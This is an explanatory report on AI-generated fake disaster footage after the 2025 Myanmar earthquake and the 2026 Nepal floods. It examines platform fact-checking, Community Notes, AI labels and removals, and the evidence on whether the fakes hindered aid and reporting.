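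Enforcement was patchy where anyone has measured it. What To Fix and Raskrinkavanje, a fact-checking organisation in Bosnia and Herzegovina, studied 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 51 had joined a Facebook revenue programme at some point, and one page collected 30 "false" ratings during a single contract. Of the accounts that Meta cut off from payments, 84 per cent later regained access, and Meta lifted more than half of the restrictions within a month. Meta did not respond to the findings. The sample is small and comes from one fact-checker, and Meta may act differently in other markets, so the percentages may not apply to pages that posted about Myanmar.

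Meta was still using fact-checkers when the earthquake struck, though many people assumed it had stopped. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. Tech.co's *Meta Not Shelving Fact-Checkers Outside of US…Yet* reported that the company was keeping its fact-checkers elsewhere. Meta planned to improve the notes during the year "before expansion to other countries", according to a statement carried by Michigan Public (2025). The US programme did not formally end until April, according to XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn*.

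The decision therefore did not stop Full Fact in Britain from rating the earthquake fakes in the days after 28 March. It mattered more for later disasters. Community Notes carry no penalties, so a correction in the United States no longer threatens an account's right to earn money, as a fact-checker's rating could.

Meta has since begun to take the same step elsewhere. On 9 September 2026 it announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It said it hoped the notes would end the need for fact-checkers there, but gave no timeline. The Straits Times reported in *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) that Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, had urged the company not to treat the notes as a direct replacement.

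In the United States, Meta counts 1.4 million Community Notes contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, and over 200 million people there saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that there is only about one published note for every 28 contributors. Many drafts never appear because Meta publishes a note only if people with opposing views agree on it.

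*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examines Instagram posts that the US bureau of Agence France-Presse had debunked since April 2025. Only 3 per cent carried a note, compared with 20.5 per cent under X's version of the system. Meta replied that its system is still new, and that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under the old programme. Both can be true if users mostly write notes on other subjects. For fake disaster videos, though, the share of debunked posts that get a note matters more than the total number of posts with notes, because a professional debunking does little on Instagram if no note follows.

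### Labels and removals after the 2026 Nepal floods

Floods in parts of Tibet and Nepal on 26 August 2026, 17 months after the earthquake, produced the same mixture of AI-generated and recycled pictures, but platform labels had become much easier to find. Nicholas, in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster* (2026), found an "AI content" label from Meta on a fabricated before-and-after picture, a notice on a YouTube video and a "Made with AI" tag on an image on X. He could also confirm AI generation with SynthID, an invisible watermark that detection software reads from the file. Cropping a corner of the frame, which was enough to hide Wan's logo in 2025, does not remove this kind of watermark so easily.

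The labels did not stop the fakes. Atkinson found in *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* (2026) that dozens of accounts had republished the before-and-after picture and that false clips were still spreading a week after the floods. One AI-generated video appeared to show a bomb hitting a dam and causing the disaster. It dated from May, and early copies had carried an AI watermark, according to SBS's *Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026). Paula Dootson of the Queensland University of Technology told SBS that people easily miss such labels, and that real footage of past events has none, which can make it harder to recognise as misleading. One recycled video had more than 360,000 views when Nicholas wrote about it, a day after the floods.

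The clearest case of a platform removing fakes involved nine missing Singaporeans. On 31 August a TikTok user posted AI-generated pictures of four of them beside real photographs of three others. Someone had probably made the fakes from pictures a travel agency had put on Facebook. The husband of one missing woman said that the image did not look like her and showed a black mark on her forehead, where she would only wear red. The Straits Times reported on the post on 1 September, and TikTok removed it the next day, after more than 150,000 views, for breaking its rules on edited media and AI-generated content. TikTok said that a dedicated task force steps up detection during disasters and had led it to remove similar posts (Sun 2026, *TikTok removes AI images of Singaporeans missing in Nepal floods*).

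TikTok acted within two days of the upload, but only after a national newspaper had drawn attention to the post, so the case is better evidence that publicity works than that the task force does. The pictures also showed real, named people whose relatives could immediately say what was wrong with the images, whereas the crowds in the Wan and Runway videos were invented and had no relatives to complain.

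## Did the fakes hinder relief and reporting?

Nobody has publicly identified a relief team, hospital or donor that acted on an AI-generated picture of the earthquake. The fakes took up fact-checkers' time, and some people who know Myanmar well believed the fakes also hindered aid. But the evidence is much stronger for other obstacles, above all the lack of phone and internet connections and the junta's control over who could deliver help.

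### Claims that the fakes obstructed aid

The most direct claim came from Htaike Htaike Aung, director of the Myanmar Internet Project, which tracks the country's internet shutdowns. She told Context that fake posts often topped people's feeds because they attract clicks and the platforms' algorithms favour them. This made it harder to find good information. "It's hindering a lot of aid efforts," she said. She gave no example of a delayed or misdirected team, and her "it" could mean either the fakes or the general lack of reliable information. In a 29 March post that Global Voices (2025) reproduced, she had blamed the shutdowns for blocking relief. She was well placed to hear from local groups, but she did not separate the effect of the fakes from that of the shutdowns.

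Social media misdirected some aid, though apparently not through AI-generated pictures. *Civic Aftershock* (Spencer, 2025), a report for the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), draws on interviews with leaders of local relief work. One recalled following online pleas for help to places where aid was already piled up, while other places went without. The pleas may well have been true when people posted them, but so few people were online that volunteers could hear repeatedly about one neighbourhood and never about the next.

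Rio told Context that a huge community abroad was turning to Facebook for news, and that its desperation for information made it particularly vulnerable. A fake could frighten these people about their relatives or influence where they sent money. Su Mon Thazin Aung, in Fulcrum's *A Crisis of Trust* (2025), describes how scammers used fake identities and celebrities' names on Facebook, Viber and Telegram to collect donations. She also writes that AI-generated and unrelated footage added to the confusion and panic, but she doesn't link any scam to an AI-generated picture.

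Other warnings were about false information in disasters generally. Jeanette Elsworth of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction told Context that it can escalate panic, delay evacuations and undermine trust in the emergency services. Landicho and Trajano, researchers at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, wrote in a May 2025 commentary that it can "potentially delay life-saving action" and fragment coordination between aid groups. They did not identify anyone in Myanmar who had acted on a fake.

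They propose that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) add safeguards against disinformation to its disaster procedures, which call for accurate and timely information but have no protocol for countering falsehoods. They also recommend national measures like those of Ukraine, which has a centre for combating disinformation and uses AI tools to detect coordinated campaigns. They accept, however, that a natural disaster differs from a war.

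The national part of this proposal fits Myanmar badly, because the national authority was the junta. Myanmar's disaster law already makes spreading disinformation a crime, and Spencer notes that the authorities often use similar offences to punish criticism of the state. A stronger national body against disinformation could easily suppress true reports of the damage.

### Time spent on checking

The best documented harm is that fakes took up fact-checkers' time, leaving them less for real reports from places such as Sagaing. The Myanmar Fact-Checking Network, a group of 16 media outlets, set up an emergency newsroom to deal with false posts about the earthquake, according to IMS's *Reporting on the Myanmar earthquake* (2025). IMS, which supports independent media, gave extra money to its partner The Red Flag, which sent the network daily alerts and editorial advice. Several of the outlets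 were struggling to keep staff after the US funding cuts, and a Red Flag representative said the newsroom was too short of people to work as fast as the emergency required.

Dealing with AI-generated video was only part of this work. The Red Flag also saw claims that the junta or pro-democracy groups were exploiting the disaster to seize territory, religious explanations of the earthquake, false health advice, and warnings of new earthquakes or tsunamis. Nobody seems to have published what share of the hours went on AI fakes.

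### Rumours that worried people and aid groups

At least one false post changed what people did. On 9 April the astrologer John Moe The predicted on TikTok that an earthquake would hit every city in Myanmar on 21 April, and told people to keep out of tall buildings. The video drew more than three million views. A Yangon resident said that many of her neighbours refused to stay in their homes that day and camped outside, according to the BBC's *TikTok astrologer arrested for predicting new Myanmar quake*. The authorities arrested the astrologer for causing panic. There is no similar account of people acting on the clips of ruined temples, possibly because those clips, unlike the prediction, gave nobody a reason to do anything in particular.

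Aid groups were worried about rumours closer to their own work. CDAC Network, which works on communication with people in disasters, consulted local organisations and journalists. Its August *Snapshot* (2025) reported that people did not know who was eligible for aid, where to get it or who was distributing it, and that rumours about aid, ethnicity and political alignment were fuelling fear. Its second *Snapshot* (2025), from November, linked harmful rumours to the lack of verified information about the damage and the assistance available. Neither edition's published summary mentions AI-generated images, but the viral clips were more than four months old by August, so the omission is weak evidence about the first days after the earthquake.

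Comments from the first month are more useful for judging whether fakes eroded trust. Insecurity Insight's *Let the World Know* (2025) analyses 2,370 comments under 16 of the most popular posts about aid. One post reported that the military was keeping more than 3,000 tons of relief supplies in Naypyidaw. Among its comments, 87 per cent condemned the military's handling of the aid and 1.8 per cent criticised the media. Under 11 posts about rescues and donations, 482 of 812 comments were positive. The analysis found no pattern of complaints about AI-generated pictures.

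This does not rule out an effect, since people discussing aid have less reason to mention fake videos than people discussing footage. But the commenters had older reasons for distrust. Many recalled Cyclone Nargis in 2008, when, they believed, the military stole donated goods and sold them in markets.

### Missing connections, permits and checkpoints

A humanitarian worker told Context that people in areas that were completely offline travelled for several days to find a connection and tell aid groups what they needed. Gus, an activist in hiding in Sagaing Region, said that help took three days to reach his town. For more than 24 hours, he and his fellow activists did not know that the earthquake had struck beyond their area. He later read the news over a secret Starlink satellite connection, which cost him 1,000 kyat (about $0.48) for two hours. The earthquake also damaged 6,700 mobile base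 stations, according to IMS, so the shutdowns did not cause all of these delays.

According to Spencer, volunteers could move and work without much interference for about a week. But from 3 April the junta required independent groups to get its permission for relief work, which could take from half an hour to more than a week. Seven or eight checkpoints stood along the bridge between Mandalay and Sagaing, and drivers carrying aid paid bribes of up to 3 million kyat (about $1,400) per vehicle. A curfew forced rescue workers to stop searching and go home by 10 p.m. In Mandalay, the authorities arrested five youth workers who were handing out donations and held them without charge.

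Spencer's interviewees are anonymous, so individual incidents are hard to check, and ICNL campaigns for the kind of groups they belonged to. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) gives a somewhat milder account of how the junta treated international aid. It found that the junta appeared to have eased restrictions in the disaster areas it controlled, while continuing to block aid and attack civilians elsewhere. The two accounts are partly compatible because Spencer writes mostly about local groups, but he also describes foreign teams that could travel only to Naypyidaw.

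The war was another obstacle. Insecurity Insight's *Myanmar’s People Are Bombed And Shelled In Masses* (2025) cites reports of 91 attacks on health care and 33 hospital bombings since the earthquake. The claims that AI fakes delayed aid lack the specific places, dates and sums of money included in the evidence for all these obstacles.

### The Copernicus map of Pa Du

One of the clearest errors about where the earthquake had done damage came from an official source and did not involve a fake. On 31 March, Copernicus, the Earth observation part of the European Union's space programme, published a satellite map of Pa Du, a village northwest of Mandalay, covered in red dots that each marked a destroyed building. A follow-up post listed more than 1,200 buildings and 8 kilometres of road as "possibly damaged or destroyed". Copernicus hedged the extent of the damage but presented the earthquake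 as its cause.

People on X who analyse satellite images soon objected that the village had burned down earlier. For Eurovision News' *Copernicus map of damage in Myanmar village after earthquake raises questions*, Hauser, who had also examined the fake Bagan clips, compared the map with a Google Earth image from 10 June 2024, nine months before the earthquake. Many of the buildings were already in ruins in that image, and only a few of those that Copernicus had marked as destroyed still looked intact. NASA's fire records showed major fires in Pa Du on 22 May and 26 June 2023, so much of the damage may date from then.

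Hauser rated the map "missing context" rather than false. That seems fair, because the earthquake could have brought down some buildings that were still standing in 2024. Copernicus had not commented when she published her findings. The caption in *Catastrophic earthquake in Myanmar* (2025), on the EU Space website, still had no correction in April 2026.

A satellite image can show that a building is in ruins, but dating the damage requires an earlier image. This matters in Myanmar, where armed conflict destroyed more than 36,000 homes and buildings between 2021 and 2022 alone (See, Opdyke and Banki, 2025). *When the ground shakes in a fractured state*, the paper that gives this figure, recommends combining earthquake assessments with data on the war and earlier disasters. It also argues that people who lost their homes in the fighting need help no less than earthquake survivors do. Aid sent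 to Pa Du because of the map might therefore have reached people who needed it, though perhaps not in the form they needed most.

There is no public evidence that anyone sent aid there because of the map. But it could have done more harm than a TikTok clip, because humanitarian organisations were using satellite assessments to find the worst damage. The humanitarian worker who spoke to Context said that cloud and limits on drone flights made this harder, and that no such tool was as effective as visiting a place and talking to people there.

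### How newsrooms verified real footage

Newsrooms used similar comparisons to verify real footage. The basic method is to match fixed features in a video, such as a road junction or the outline of a pagoda, with satellite images of the place, then check an older image to see whether the damage is new. This takes several people even for a short report. The BBC credits five with verification on one video about the earthquake.

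For example, an airstrike reportedly hit the area of Nawng Len, a village in Shan State, at 12:54 p.m. on 28 March, minutes after the earthquake. Myanmar Witness, a project that investigates abuses in the war, matched photographs of damaged buildings and a crater to the village, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's *Airstrikes continued to hit earthquake-stricken Myanmar despite SAC ceasefire*. Bellingcat's *Open Sources Show Myanmar Junta Airstrike Damages Despite Post-Earthquake Ceasefire* (2025) adds that the buildings were still intact in satellite imagery from late January. The imagery alone doesn't show whether a bomb or the earthquake destroyed them, but the crater points to a bomb.

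Sky News also combined satellite images with videos from social media, in a story that Radio X carried as *Devastation in Myanmar*. It had no satellite imagery of Sagaing yet, but it verified videos showing toppled buildings and flattened pagodas there. But one journalist told Spencer that their main source was posts by the public and relief workers, and some media had to use such posts unverified.

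Tohoku University (2025) found that news reports still located damage in smaller and smaller administrative areas as the weeks passed. It analysed more than 750 reports in English and Japanese, of which 25 per cent were about Bangkok, 24 per cent about Mandalay and 12 per cent about Naypyidaw. The reports were best at identifying damaged landmarks, but usually described damaged housing only in general terms or by district. The study did not measure how many reports used a fake, but its findings suggest that the fakes did not stop journalists from building up a more detailed picture.

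### Did the blackout make the fakes more persuasive?

Rio told Context that the lack of information from Myanmar was fuelling misinformation. She is probably right about people abroad, who had few real pictures of Mandalay to compare with the fakes. The fakes also fitted what little they knew. In the BBC's *Inside Mandalay*, reporters describe finding at least one collapsed building in nearly every street they turned into. A viewer who believed a fake scene was therefore still right that the city had suffered terribly.

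The blackout also gave careful viewers a reason to suspect high-quality footage. Full Fact treated the Runway compilation's high quality and wide coverage as signs that it might be fake, because even established news organisations were struggling to get information out. This was sensible, but the same reasoning would cast doubt on a genuine drone video from Mandalay. There does not seem to be a documented case of people dismissing real earthquake footage as AI-generated, so this harm is only a possibility.

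The blackout must have kept many people inside Myanmar from seeing the fakes. Someone like Gus, paying for two hours of internet, was in far more danger from a lack of news than from a false video of Bagan.

Fakes set in Bangkok, however, spread widely without a blackout. Nobody appears to have compared how many people believed them with how many believed similar fakes set in Mandalay, which would be necessary to find out how much more persuasive the blackout made the fakes.
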